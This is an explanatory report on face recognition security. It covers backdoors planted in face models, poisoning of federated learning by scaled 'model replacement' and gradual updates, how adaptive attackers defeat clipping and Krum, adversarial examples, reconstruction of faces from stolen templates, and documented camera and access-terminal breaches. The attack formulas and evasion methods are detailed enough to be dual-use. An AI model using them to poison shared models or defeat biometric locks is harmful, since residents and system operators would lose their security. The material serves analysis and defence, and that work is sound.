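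Zehavi and colleagues suggest checking for their own attack by counting the independent directions in which the last layer's output can vary, which standard software can do. Removing a direction leaves 511 instead of 512. They also explain that an attacker can evade this check by filling the gap with a direction that the original layer ignored. Comparing the file with the original public model would show that the last layer had changed, but honest retraining of that layer would change it too. A manufacturer could replace the layer with a new one trained on its own pictures, which should remove the tampering because the attack changes only that layer.

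The lock with two models described earlier would also keep out a merged intruder, as long as nobody had altered the second model in the same way. To catch a hidden person, a street camera would have to raise an alert when either model found a match. Le Roux and colleagues mention a related defence that compares models running side by side, but they point out that at least one must be known to be clean.

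The developer who trains the model has the best chance of stopping data poisoning. Le Roux and colleagues noticed that a network learns a poisoned identity faster than any real person, because a patch is simpler than a face. Their defence removes the ten identities the network learns fastest early in training. On five model designs, the backdoor disappeared within 3,000 batches, and the final models were about as accurate as clean ones. The researchers also recommend limiting the number of pictures per person, which would make it hard to put 2,500 altered pictures under one name. Neither measure protects a buyer from a dishonest developer, or from someone who alters the weights after training.

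### Has anyone done this outside a laboratory?

None of these studies reports a backdoored face model in a product already sold or installed. In every experiment, the researchers planted the backdoor themselves, in models they had trained or downloaded. FIBA got past commercial door devices, but it did not alter their models.

The lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none. A backdoor that passes acceptance tests also goes unnoticed in daily use until someone presents the trigger, and then the entry log records an ordinary visit by a resident. If the backdoor instead hides a person from recognition, there is no alert to investigate. A digital signature on the model file wouldn't rule out a backdoor either, because it proves who released the file, not what the training data contained.

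A dishonest supplier also has easier options, such as a secret administrator password, which would open the same locks without a trigger or an insider. The door terminals that Trend Micro tested in 2020 had password flaws without any tampering. A supplier would choose a backdoor in the weights mainly because it is harder to find and easier to deny. An inspector who finds a secret password in the software knows what it is for, but a supplier can explain an altered last layer as routine retraining.

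## Does training one model across many homes spread attacks or resist them?

A manufacturer can also use federated learning to train its model on pictures from customers' homes without collecting them. Anyone who controls a customer's device can then plant a backdoor, as a dishonest supplier could, because every device sends updates that have some influence on the model's weights. Averaging thousands of updates dilutes a malicious one, but an attacker can cancel the dilution by scaling up their update.

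### Averaging the homes' models

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the standard method, federated averaging. In each round, the server picks some devices at random and sends them the current weights. Each device trains for a few passes over its own data and returns its new weights. The server then takes an average that gives devices with more data more influence:

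$$w_{t+1}=\sum_{k}\frac{n_k}{n}\,w^{k}_{t+1}$$

Here $w^{k}_{t+1}$ are the weights that device $k$ returns, $n_k$ is the number of examples it trained on, and $n$ is the total number of examples across all participating devices. The result is the new global model, which the server sends out to start the next round.

Averaging two networks doesn't always produce a working one. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two networks trained from different random starting points, the averaged network performed badly. When both networks had started from the same weights, the average performed better than either network alone. All devices therefore begin each round with the same global model.

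Federated learning suits data that users label through ordinary use, such as when a doorbell owner names a visitor. Faces are difficult because a face model has to learn from a very large number of people, while a doorbell camera mostly records the same few. McMahan and colleagues left devices that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work.

### Do home cameras learn this way?

It is unclear whether any home face recognition product uses federated learning. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) lists three commercial uses, none involving faces: Google's Gboard keyboard, Apple's Siri and credit-risk prediction at WeBank, a Chinese bank. *Applications of Federated Learning in Smart Cities* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) describes the method as not yet very popular in smart-city development. However, *A Survey on Federated Learning in Human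 Sensing* (2025) cites papers on federated face recognition from 2021 and 2022.

Federated learning would be most useful to a company that keeps pictures inside the home but still wants to improve its model. Such a company could train in the background without customers noticing. Amazon has little need for federated learning, since Ring's servers already hold the face data. A lock doesn't need it to recognise a new resident either, because enrolment adds a template without changing the model's weights.

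### One home against nine

Suppose ten homes with equal amounts of data train a model together, and look at just one of its weights, which currently stands at 2.0. Training is almost finished, so nine homes send back 2.0. The tenth belongs to an attacker who wants the weight to be 5.0. Sending 5.0 would raise the average only to 2.3, so the attacker sends 32:

$$\frac{9\times 2.0+32}{10}=5.0$$

Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, called this model replacement. With $G$ as the current global model and $X$ as the model the attacker wants, the attacker submits

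$$\tilde{L}\approx\frac{n}{\eta}\,(X-G)+G$$

In this formula, $n$ is the number of participants and $\eta$ is a setting that controls how far the server moves the model each round. In the example, $n/\eta$ is 10, which gives $10\times(5-2)+2=32$. The formula works best late in training, when the honest homes' changes nearly cancel out. An attacker who doesn't know $n/\eta$ can try larger and larger factors and check how the next global model behaves.

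Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures of animals and vehicles. The server chose ten of 100 participants in each round. The attacker wanted the model to mistake certain cars, such as green ones or those in front of a striped wall, for birds. One attacker in one round raised the success rate to almost 100%, after which it gradually declined. Accuracy on other pictures didn't suffer. An attacker who trained on mislabelled pictures without scaling up the result had no success in one round.

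In a second task, predicting the next word a person types, eight attackers among about 80,000 participants were enough for the attack to succeed 50% of the time. Backdoors lasted longest when the attacker planted them late in training. They also seemed to last longer if the trigger was rare in other participants' data, since honest homes can correct a mistake about green cars only if they have pictures of green cars.

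### Capping and filtering the updates

The simplest defence is clipping, which limits how far one participant can move the model. With a cap of 1.0 in the example, the attacker can send at most 3.0, and the average is 2.1 instead of 5.0. Among 1,000 homes, the same attacker would move the average by only 0.001.

A real server applies the cap to the length of a device's whole list of changes, $\Delta_k$, instead of to each weight separately. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019) gives the rule, with $M$ as the cap:

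$$\Delta_k'=\frac{\Delta_k}{\max\!\big(1,\ \lVert\Delta_k\rVert/M\big)}$$

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) reports a CIFAR-10 test in which clipping cut a backdoor's success rate from 90% to 26% without harming ordinary accuracy. Tighter clipping and a little random noise reduced it to 16%.

An attacker can get around the cap by taking part in every round and adding 0.1 each time, which would bring the weight to 5.0 after 30 rounds if nobody corrected it. Honest homes correct it if the weight matters for their own pictures. If each of them undoes a tenth of the error per round, the weight settles at about 3.1. But a backdoor can use weights that honest pictures hardly affect, which honest homes do little to correct. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) describes gradual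 poisoning as more realistic than model replacement because it requires no special access to the system.

Robust aggregation replaces the average with a rule that gives outliers less influence. The server can take the median of the values it receives for each weight, or drop the highest and lowest before averaging (a trimmed mean). A rule called Krum selects the one update closest to its neighbours. In the example with ten homes, all three rules would give 2.0 despite the outlier of 32.

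*BackFed* (Dao, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) compared such defences on CIFAR-10 with an attacker who controlled 10% of the devices. The table shows how often the backdoor worked. The last two columns give averages over the final 30 rounds of a 300-round attack.

| Server's rule | One round, scaled updates | Many rounds, fixed trigger | Many rounds, calculated trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 99.4% | 58.2% | 100% |
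| Clipping | 0.0% | 48.9% | 100% |
| Trimmed mean | 0.8% | 82.6% | 100% |
| Median | 49.8% | 59.5% | 100% |
| Krum | 75.8% | 5.1% | 100% |

Clipping stopped the sudden attack completely but barely slowed the gradual one. Krum stopped the gradual attack completely but barely slowed the sudden one, because the sudden attack's scaled updates resembled one another and so looked like a consensus. Using the trimmed mean against the gradual attack with a fixed trigger was worse than using no defence.

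The attacker computed the trigger in the last column to resemble what the model already associates with the target, and it worked up to 60% of the time before any poisoning began. The trigger is therefore similar to the adversarial patches described earlier, and its success partly reflects a weakness in the unpoisoned model that no rule for combining updates can remove.

### Combining two kinds of defence

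*Hammer and Anvil* (Fenaux, Wang and colleagues, 2025) explains why single defences keep failing. Clipping and outlier filters work against updates that differ greatly from the honest ones. Updates that differ only slightly get through, but a server can usually remove their effect by training the combined model a little more on clean data. An attacker who faces only one of these defences makes the difference large or small, whichever that defence handles badly.

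Fenaux and colleagues gave their attacker every advantage, including knowledge of the server's rule, its settings and all the honest updates in each round. With 20 participants, one malicious device was enough to defeat either clipping or Krum. The most resistant of the seven existing or single defences they tested failed against four malicious devices. Krum evidently did well in Dao and colleagues' test because the attacker didn't adapt to it.

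Three combinations of an outlier filter and retraining on clean data resisted attack in every test. This is the most encouraging recent result for defenders, though the experiments don't prove that no attack can get past both defences. The server needs its own clean data set, about 1% to 4% as large as all the participants' data combined. A face recognition company would probably have one, but the tests didn't use faces.

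### Privacy gets in the way of inspection

A shared model can reveal information about pictures that never leave the home. Zheng and colleagues cite an experiment with a shared model that learned to tell men from women in photographs. By examining the model, an attacker could work out with up to 90% accuracy whether a participant's picture was in the training data.

Some systems therefore use secure aggregation, which lets the server learn the total of all updates but no individual one. For example, two homes that each have an update of 2.0 can agree on a secret random number, such as 7.3. One home adds it to its update and sends 9.3, while the other subtracts it and sends −5.3. The server adds these and gets the correct total, 4.0, but neither number reveals the home's actual update. In real systems, each home does this with many partners and for every weight in the model.

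The same masking would hide the attacker's 32. Bagdasaryan and colleagues pointed out that the server could neither detect a malicious update nor identify its sender. In 2018 they called anomaly detection under secure aggregation a difficult open problem. Clipping is easier to reconcile with privacy because, as Fenaux and colleagues note, a device can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that its update is within the cap without revealing the update. Outlier filters need to compare updates with one another, so a manufacturer that wants the stronger combined defence may have to give up some privacy.

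### Sunglasses that change the answer

Two recent experiments used faces, but their models classified hair colour rather than identifying people. In *Beyond Corner Patches*, Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) trained a model with eight participants, two of them malicious. These two digitally added sunglasses to pictures of people and labelled the edited pictures "black hair". They also trained their updates to stay close to the global model so that the server would not treat them as outliers.

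The sunglasses produced the wrong answer between 60% and 95% of the time against plain averaging and four defences, on two network designs. On one design, defended by a version of Krum that averages several updates, an ordinary backdoor worked 52% of the time and the disguised one 84.5%. Accuracy on clean pictures was lower under the disguised attack, at 79.5% compared with 89.9% under the ordinary one.

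Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026) compared black and white masks and sunglasses in *Color Matters*, a follow-up with ten participants, again two of them malicious. Without a defence, the attack succeeded 85% to 100% of the time, while accuracy on clean pictures stayed around 88%. White accessories worked about four to nine percentage points better for making the model output "blond", and black ones for "black". A defence tested against only one version of a trigger may therefore do worse against another.

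These results show that ordinary-looking accessories can serve as triggers in federated learning, but they are weaker evidence about locks. A hair-colour model picks from four fixed answers, whereas a lock compares embeddings, and a backdoor in an embedding model usually requires an insider who enrols with the trigger. The sunglasses were also added digitally, and a trigger that works in edited pictures may fail at a door. In Le Roux and colleagues' webcam test, the sticky-note trigger usually failed on a different day.

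### How many locks would an attacker need?

Two malicious participants out of eight is a quarter, which would be 250,000 locks in a fleet of a million. Shejwalkar and colleagues, two of whom worked at Google, objected that most research on the subject assumes an unrealistically large share of malicious participants. They noted that controlling 25% of Gboard's installations would mean controlling 250 million phones.

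They also tested smaller shares of attackers, who wanted to make the model worse for everyone. When 0.01% of participants sent manipulated updates to a server that used plain averaging, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 86.6% to 82.9%. When the server used existing robust rules for combining updates, including simple clipping, manipulated updates from even 1% of participants reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point in most tests. An attacker would therefore have trouble locking a whole city out of its homes this way, provided the manufacturer clips updates.

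Their results don't cover backdoors, which leave ordinary accuracy intact, so the manufacturer has less reason to look for a problem. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that some backdoors survived clipping and noise if the attacker controlled at least 5% of the participants in a round.

Suppose a server picks 1,000 of a million locks in each round. An attacker who buys 100 locks will have one in about one round in ten, and rarely more than one at a time. Without clipping, one lock in one round might be enough to plant a backdoor. With clipping, an attacker who needed 5% of a typical round would have to control about 50,000 locks, and anyone who can take over that many remotely can probably open those doors already. The backdoor would also work on the other 950,000 locks, but someone would have to go to each door wearing the trigger.

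A large fleet is therefore harder to poison than a small one, but only if the server limits each participant's influence. According to Shejwalkar and colleagues, the federated systems in commercial use in 2021 all relied on plain averaging, which sets no such limit. The estimate of 50,000 also assumes that every participant is a real lock. If the server accepts updates from any program that imitates a lock, the attacker doesn't need to buy or hack any, so each lock must be able to prove to the server that it is real.

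### Roh and Fang's experiment

In *Robust Smart Home Face Recognition under Starving Federated Data*, Roh and Fang (2022) describe FLATS, a method meant to protect a federated model from another danger, adversarial examples, which an attacker presents after training. They used 17,534 pictures of 105 celebrities and a standard network, ResNet-34. When the network was trained the usual way, with all the pictures in one place, it identified the right celebrity 97.8% of the time. When the pictures were divided among five simulated homes, four of which took part in each of ten training rounds, accuracy was 82.5%.

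They then altered the test pictures with a simple attack, the fast gradient sign method:

$$x^*=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here $J$ measures the model's error on picture $x$ with correct name $y$ and weights $\theta$. The attack calculates whether raising or lowering each colour value in the picture would increase the error, then changes the value by $\varepsilon$ in that direction. Roh and Fang set $\varepsilon$ to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, a change that is hard to see, and accuracy fell to 6.5%.

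Adversarial training adds such pictures to the training data with their correct names, so that the model learns to ignore the changes. In FLATS, some of the homes selected for each round do this with a fixed share of their pictures. Roh and Fang tested the resulting model against the simple attack, a variant of it with a random starting point, and Square Attack, which searches for damaging changes by trial and error. The table omits the variant because accuracy against it was within about one point of accuracy against the simple attack.

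| Homes using adversarial training | Share of altered pictures | Clean pictures | Simple attack | Square Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 82.5% | 6.5% | – |
| 1 | 50% | 85.7% | 54.1% | 60.5% |
| 2 | 50% | 83.1% | 66.7% | 71.0% |
| 3 | 50% | 73.9% | 71.9% | 72.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 71.5% | 70.2% | 71.2% |
| 4 | 50% | 30.7% | 74.1% | 66.6% |

For a lock, two homes look like a better choice than three, which Roh and Fang considered the best balance. Going from two to three gains about five points against the simple attack but loses nine on clean pictures, and nearly all the pictures a lock processes are clean.

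The last row overstates how well the model resists attack. An attacker can always leave a picture unaltered, so accuracy against a competent attacker can't be higher than accuracy on clean pictures, but the model did more than twice as well on pictures altered by the simple attack. That attack uses the correct name to calculate the pattern it adds, so the pattern may contain a hint about the name, and the model probably learned to use the hint. Accuracy was also higher under the simple attack when two homes had only very bright pictures. With four homes using adversarial training on half their pictures, accuracy was 10.4% on clean pictures and 69% under the simple attack.

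At least some of the altered test pictures were computed on a different network, AlexNet, and attacks usually weaken when they move between models. An easier test may therefore partly explain the rise from 6.5% to about 72%. Roh and Fang acknowledge that their attacks were closely related and that stronger ones would have made the results more convincing.

### From five homes to a city

Roh and Fang's experiment does not support either of their conclusions well. They concluded that adversarial attacks could seriously damage the security of an entire city that relies on a federated model, and that adversarial training should be mandatory.

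An adversarial example affects only the cameras it is shown to, so it doesn't spread through federated learning. A shared model lets an attacker calculate the example once and reuse it on other cameras, but that is equally true when the manufacturer trains the model in its own data centre. An attack that spreads through training needs a participant who teaches the model something false, and the study had no malicious participant with a target. In some runs, two homes had pictures with the eyes covered, which Roh and Fang compared to a backdoor, but they don't describe anyone giving those pictures a false name.

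The study's model matched every face to one of 105 celebrities, so it couldn't reject strangers, which is the main thing a lock has to do. Its errors were cases where it confused one celebrity with another, so the error rate doesn't show how often a burglar would get in.

The simulated homes also differed from real ones. In the main experiment, every home had pictures of the same celebrities. Roh and Fang report that each device held around 2,454 face images. Adding homes made the ordinary federated model worse because each home had fewer pictures. With 20 homes, half of them selected in each round, accuracy was 2.7%. More data and longer training would surely help, but little can be inferred about a whole city from a method that stopped working at 20 homes.

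The warning about a whole city is more plausible for the attack Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested than for the one in Roh and Fang's own experiment. A citywide attack would require many doors that take part in training the same model, a server that doesn't limit updates, and a backdoor that works on real faces at real doors.

### What adversarial training leaves open

A malicious participant may also be able to undo adversarial training. *Adversarial Robustness Unhardening via Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack that uses model replacement to swap a hardened model for an ordinary one. Because the attackers may not have an ordinary model, the paper also examines how a few cooperating participants could extract one from the hardened model during training. A manufacturer that relies on adversarial training would therefore still have to clip updates.

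Chen and colleagues tried in 2024 to train a model against their enrolment patch and failed, which is another reason for caution. Training against one kind of change doesn't necessarily help against another. FLATS used slight changes to every pixel, which an intruder at a door can't make without getting behind the camera's sensor, and someone who can do that could feed in a resident's photograph instead. An intruder at the door can, however, wear a patch, which changes a small area a great deal.

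Adversarial training also doesn't protect against a printed photograph of a resident, because the model recognises the face correctly. Nor does it protect against a stolen administrator password, a forged update or a false watchlist entry.

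## What have real breaches broken, and what can be done with stolen face data?

Weak passwords, shared keys and badly protected servers caused the best-documented breaches of camera and door systems. The published accounts don't describe anyone altering a face model or wearing a pattern calculated to fool one. Some of these breaches still exposed most of a city's cameras or the customers of hundreds of brands, because the devices shared a server, an account or a key.

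### A QR code that opened the door

The security company Kaspersky (2024) found 24 flaws in a face recognition terminal made by ZKTeco. ZKTeco is one of the world's largest suppliers of biometric access hardware, according to Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal*. Offices, hospitals and chemical plants use face recognition terminals like this one. Distributors sell the ZKTeco terminal under various names, so a building manager may not know who made it.

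The terminal accepts QR codes as well as faces. It put the text of each code directly into a database query, so text written in the database's query language could change the query. When the researchers showed it such a code, the terminal treated them as the last person it had let in, without using the face model.

Other flaws let an attacker on the same network copy files, add faces or run commands. According to *QR code SQL injection and other vulnerabilities in a popular biometric terminal*, Kaspersky's technical account on Securelist, the terminal came with no password on its management connection. Owners could set one, but only a number of up to six digits, which a program can guess. Every service also ran with full privileges, so a flaw in any of them could give an attacker control of the whole device.

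An attacker could download a resident's photograph from the terminal, print it and hold it up to the camera. Kaspersky says this works only if the terminal's warmth detection is off.

The team examined one unused terminal and didn't report any real break-ins. When it published its findings, it didn't know whether ZKTeco had released patches. Nobody has published a count of the terminals at risk.

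Trend Micro had tested a different ZKTeco terminal in 2020, the one that sent its secret value unencrypted. The researchers could enrol an invented user and make that user an administrator on every connected terminal. On another maker's system, they imitated a terminal and sent the server a photograph of a registered user, along with a setting that switched off the liveness check. The server recognised the face correctly and sent the command to open the door. A better recognition model would also have matched the photograph, and a better liveness model would not have helped because the check was off.

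### One supplier behind 300 brands

Meari, a Chinese company, makes cameras and software that other companies sell under their own names. In May 2026 the researcher Sammy Azdoufal disclosed flaws in its platform. eSecurity Planet's *Over 1 Million Baby Monitors and Security Cameras Exposed Through Meari Flaws* puts the number of brands at more than 300.

Meari's cameras send alerts to a central message server, and each owner's app subscribes to the alerts from that owner's cameras. The server checked who was allowed to send messages but not who was allowed to receive them, so anyone with an ordinary account could subscribe to every camera at once (Beardsley, 2026, *Meari MQTT broker missing per-device subscribe ACL*). Azdoufal reported seeing messages from more than 2,000 cameras within minutes on one regional server. The messages contained links to pictures taken when a camera detected movement,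 and eSecurity Planet reports that the links needed no password and never expired.

Meari also weakened its security by building the same secrets into the apps of several brands, including material for signing requests to its servers. A signature is supposed to prove that a request comes from a genuine app, but anyone who takes an app apart can extract the secrets and sign their own requests. *Meari SDK hardcoded cryptographic keys* (Beardsley, 2026) reports that the secrets worked across brands that used the same software. If each device had used a separate key, a key extracted from one would not have worked elsewhere.

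The figure of a million counts the cameras that were exposed, not those that somebody watched. Beardsley rates both flaws as causing a serious loss of confidentiality but no direct effect on integrity, so by themselves they let an outsider see other people's alerts but not change anything. OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33356* (2026) lists exploitation of the message-server flaw as "none", but that entry dates from the day of the disclosure, and a spy with a normal account would have looked much like a customer.

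These findings don't concern face recognition, but they give less reason to expect that a city with many brands of camera has many independent systems. In the earlier calculation, using five different models cut the number of exposed devices by almost three quarters, but having 300 brands gave no such protection against Meari's flaws because they shared one supplier. Meari had also failed to respond earlier, when the US cybersecurity agency CISA contacted it about a flaw affecting its CloudEdge cameras, according to GCVE's *CVE-2025-11757* (2025).

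Other suppliers have had similar problems. In 2019 the security engineer Paul Marrapese found critical flaws in millions of cameras, baby monitors and doorbells. Scientific American's *The hacked cameras behind the wave of assassinations in Iran* reports that dozens of brands sold the devices, but a few manufacturers built them with the same software libraries. Mager and Forte, who studied a Wansview home camera, cite an estimate that at least a million devices depend on the same cloud platform, AJCloud. As background, they mention a flaw that would let any user obtain source code, credentials and certificates without logging in.

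### One account for every customer

Verkada, a Californian company, sells cloud-connected cameras whose footage customers can search by face. In March 2021 intruders obtained the administrator access that Verkada's staff used to support customers. The US Federal Trade Commission, which sued the company in 2024, said the intruders could watch more than 150,000 live cameras, including some in psychiatric hospitals, women's health clinics and prisons. Verkada found in its own investigation that they had actually viewed video or images from 97 customers.

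The public learned of the breach because the intruders contacted journalists. The intruders had administrator access, so they could use the face search without having to fool it.

The Commission also described an earlier intrusion, in December 2020, into an old server that Verkada had used to build its cameras' firmware. The intruder used the server to attack other websites, and Verkada learned of it when Amazon's cloud service noticed the traffic. The complaint doesn't allege that anyone altered the firmware. An intruder more interested in the cameras might have tried to, because a build server is one of the few places where a single change could reach a whole fleet.

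### Tehran's traffic cameras

On 28 February 2026 an airstrike killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. An intelligence official and a person briefed on the operation, both anonymous, told the Associated Press that hacked street cameras had helped Israel plan it. The person briefed on the operation said that almost all of Tehran's traffic cameras had been hacked for years and that their data went to servers in Israel, according to the Associated Press report *Iran Built a Vast Camera Network to Control Dissent*, published in SecurityWeek. At least one camera showed where people parked near the leadership's compound. Algorithms helped to work out addresses and routes to work.

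The Financial Times had reported the story first, also from two unnamed people. The Times of Israel's *Israel hacked Tehran traffic cameras to track Khamenei ahead of assassination* repeats the Financial Times's account that the cameras helped to track bodyguards. The two newspapers may have used the same sources, so their reports don't necessarily confirm each other. But there had been earlier signs of hacking. In 2022 a group claimed to have hacked more than 5,000 cameras around Tehran, and in September 2025 an Iranian member of parliament said, "All the cameras at our intersections are in the hands of Israel."

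How the intruders got in is not public. Security researcher Matt Brown told Scientific American he suspects the cameras were on a private network. Designers of such networks often assume outsiders can't get in, so they don't put passwords on the cameras, and an intruder who does get in can access all of them.

There is no public evidence that anyone attacked or misused a face recognition model in this operation. The Associated Press mentions face recognition only in connection with the subway cameras that Iran uses to find women without a headscarf. According to Forbidden Stories, the Iranian researcher Nima Fatemi infers from indirect evidence that the authorities also used FindFace, a Russian product, during the protests of December 2025 and January 2026. Israel could have run its own face recognition on the stolen video. A former Israeli security official told the Associated Press that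 seeing a person's face on a screen helps commanders decide whether to strike, but this describes a person looking at a picture, not face recognition software.

Tehran is nevertheless the closest known case to Roh and Fang's warning about a whole city. If the anonymous account is right, one intruder had access to nearly all of the city's traffic cameras for years without changing how any of them recognised anything. Some cameras already send face templates along with the video, and Scientific American notes that an intruder in such a system could steal the templates too.

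The effects went beyond Iran. Russia's security services responded by switching off a camera system meant to protect the country's leaders, according to a Financial Times report relayed by NEWSru.co.il's *FT* (2026). In Israel, hackers broke into more than 250 cameras, some near strategic sites, between April 2025 and April 2026, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Выявлен взлом сотен камер наблюдения возле стратегических объектов* (2026).

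### Are attacks on face models rare, or just hard to notice?

In the ZKTeco, Meari and Verkada cases, an outsider could act as someone or something the system already trusted, such as an administrator, a customer or another device. An attacker who can add a face to a terminal's list has little reason to spend weeks computing an adversarial patch. These cases belong in the lower rows of the earlier table of entry points, where the reach is greatest.

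The owners' monitoring didn't reveal these problems. Outside researchers found the flaws at ZKTeco and Meari, and Verkada's intruders publicised their own break-in. Most of what the public knows about the Tehran case came from hackers' leaks and anonymous officials. If owners miss intrusions that should leave traces in server logs, they will probably also miss the use of a backdoored face model.

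A simple calculation shows how little the absence of cases proves. Suppose that $n$ attacks on face models have happened and that each has an independent probability $d$ of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is approximately

$$e^{-nd}$$

which falls to 5% when $nd=3$. Zero known cases therefore rules out, at the usual 95% level, more than about $3/d$ attacks. If half of all attacks become public, there have probably been no more than six. If one in a hundred does, there could have been 300.

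Fraud against face checks on phones does come to light. In 2021, prosecutors in Shanghai described two men who bought photographs, turned them into moving faces and fed them to a tax system through altered phones, all without touching the face recognition model's weights. The men then issued false invoices worth about 500 million yuan. Investigators can follow the victims and accounts that false invoices leave behind, but a stranger who walks through an apartment entrance and takes nothing leaves only a false entry in the log.

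Burglars and other ordinary criminals probably seldom attack face models, since they have easier methods. The public record supports almost no conclusion about intelligence services, which have the resources to prepare such attacks, need only a few successes and have strong reasons to keep them secret.

### What two open databases contained

In 2019, researchers working with vpnMentor, a website that reviews privacy software, found an unprotected database belonging to BioStar 2, an access control platform from the South Korean company Suprema. It contained 27.8 million records, including the fingerprints of more than a million people, face images and face recognition data, unencrypted passwords, and logs of who had entered which building. The researchers could also change records and add users, so an intruder could have given themselves access to buildings.

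SenseNets, a Chinese company, sold software for tracking people through a city's cameras. The Dutch researcher Victor Gevers found that anyone on the internet could open its database, which held records on more than 2.5 million people. The records contained names, identity card numbers, home addresses, birth dates, employers and photographs. The database also held about 6.7 million locations from the previous 24 hours, each linked to a camera at a place such as a hotel, a mosque or a police station. Many of the locations were in Xinjiang, where the Chinese government closely monitors the Uyghur minority.

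The researchers read these two databases without breaking any protection, and anyone else who found them could have done the same, though that doesn't prove anyone stole the data. In both cases the most damaging material was ordinary personal data. A stalker can use a name, an address and a record of someone's movements that day without face recognition.

### Turning a template back into a face

Suppliers sometimes present templates as harmless because nobody can read a face from a list of numbers. A neural network can, at least approximately. The attacker takes a large collection of public photographs and runs each one through the recognition model $f$, which gives any number of pairs of a face and its embedding. They then train a second network, $D$, to go the other way, for example by looking for

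$$\min_D\;\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\lVert D(f(x))-x\rVert^2+\lambda\big(1-s(f(D(f(x))),f(x))\big)\Big]$$

The first part penalises differences between the rebuilt picture and the photograph $x$. The second penalises differences between their embeddings, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. After training $D$, the attacker feeds it stolen templates and gets faces out. A shared model makes this easier, because the attacker can get the embeddings for training from one lock bought in a shop, then rebuild faces from templates stolen from any lock of that line.

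In *On the Reconstruction of Face Images from Deep Face Templates*, Mai, Cao and colleagues (2018) tested whether faces can be rebuilt from templates, using a version of FaceNet. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000, 95.2% of the rebuilt faces matched the picture the template came from, but only 58% matched a different picture of the same person. The second figure matters more to somebody who steals a template from an office to enter the victim's home, where the lock stores a different picture.

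Image generators have improved much since then. In 2023 Shahreza and Marcel rebuilt faces with a generator that also models the shape of the head. They showed cameras the rebuilt faces, both printed on paper and displayed on screens, and found that recognition systems could still accept them. At a real door, such a picture would also have to get past liveness detection, like any other photograph.

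Most burglars would have no use for a face rebuilt from a stolen template. Someone who knows the victim's name can usually find a photograph online, which is better than a reconstruction. Rebuilding matters more when the template has no name or picture attached, as in a log of unnamed visitors. A face search website may be able to find the person from the rebuilt face.

### Linking two databases

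If two buildings run the same face recognition model, an attacker with templates from both can find the people who use both buildings without reconstructing their faces. The attacker calculates a similarity score for each pair of templates and keeps the pairs that score above a threshold. This might link an anonymous member of a support group to a named resident of an apartment block.

An attacker who compares the faces of a building's 1,500 residents with those of a gym's 5,000 members has 7.5 million pairs to check. At a false match rate of 1 in 1,000,000, about seven or eight pairs will be falsely matched. If 100 people belong to both and the model recognises 95% of them, more than nine out of ten links will be correct. If the second database is as large as SenseNets', the same threshold produces about 3,750 false links, and the attacker needs either a much stricter threshold or other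 details, such as age and sex, to filter them out.

Replacing a model after a breach doesn't make the stolen templates useless. A template from one model is meaningless to another, but a single table of numbers can convert it. In *Canonical Face Embeddings*, McNeely-White, Sattelberg and colleagues (2022) studied ten recognition models that differed in design or training. When both templates came from the same model, the system accepted 96% of genuine pairs on average, at a loose false match rate of 1 in 100. When one template was converted from another model, it still accepted 95%. An attacker who has both models can calculate the table by running the same public photographs through each.

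### Templates that can be replaced

In 2001, IBM researchers Ratha, Connell and Bolle proposed cancelable biometrics, which means storing a deliberately distorted version of the template. After a theft, the operator chooses a new distortion and the stolen version stops working. The distortion should be hard to reverse, and two distorted templates of one person should be impossible to link.

A secret rotation is the simplest example. The system multiplies every embedding by a matrix $Q$ that turns all arrows in the same way. Angles between arrows stay the same, so

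$$s(Qa,Qb)=s(a,b)$$

and accuracy doesn't suffer at all. But anyone who learns $Q$ can undo the rotation. With embeddings of 512 numbers, an attacker who knows both versions of about 512 independent embeddings can calculate $Q$. In a building with 1,500 residents, photographs of enough named residents and a copy of the model would give a rough estimate. This is essentially the same calculation that converts one model's embeddings into another's.

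BioHashing, a method from 2004, throws information away as well. In a simplified version, the system rotates the embedding and keeps only the sign of each number, so 512 numbers become 512 bits. If two embeddings are an angle $\theta$ apart, the probability that a given bit differs is

$$\frac{\theta}{\pi}$$

Two pictures that score 0.6 are about 53 degrees apart, so around 151 of their 512 bits will differ. Pictures of strangers that are 90 degrees apart will differ in about 256. The actual count varies by about ten bits either way, which is like adding a random error of roughly 0.05 to the score. Most clear matches still pass, but some pairs close to the threshold end up on the wrong side. Using 2,048 bits would halve the error.

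Keeping only the sign of each number doesn't help much if the key leaks. An attacker who knows the rotation can treat each bit as +1 or −1 and rotate the list back. For a typical embedding, the result scores about 0.80 against the original, well above a threshold of 0.6. The attacker could then try to rebuild a face from it.

Kong, Cheung and colleagues pointed out in *An Analysis of BioHashing and Its Variants* (2006) that early tests of BioHashing reported error rates close to zero because each user had a personal key and the tests assumed that impostors never had it. Those tests mostly measured the strength of the key rather than the biometric. A visitor who arrives at an apartment entrance without a card can't supply a personal key, so the panel has to store one, and the protection then depends on hardware that keeps the key away from an intruder.

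### Comparing faces without decrypting them

Ordinary encryption protects face templates in a stolen file but not on a running server, which has to decrypt them to compare them. Homomorphic encryption lets the server compare templates without decrypting them, because it allows calculations on encrypted numbers. It suits face matching well because the similarity score is mostly multiplication and addition. The server sends the encrypted score to whoever holds the key, who decrypts only the score.

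Matching encrypted templates loses very little accuracy, since the calculation is nearly the same as for unencrypted ones. The main drawbacks are the extra time and storage. In *Secure Face Matching Using Fully Homomorphic Encryption* (Boddeti, 2018), comparing one pair of 512-number templates took about 0.01 seconds, and each encrypted template took up 16 kilobytes, compared with two for an unencrypted one. A hundredth of a second is fast enough for a lock that checks one claimed identity, but a panel that checked 1,500 residents one by one would take 15 seconds.

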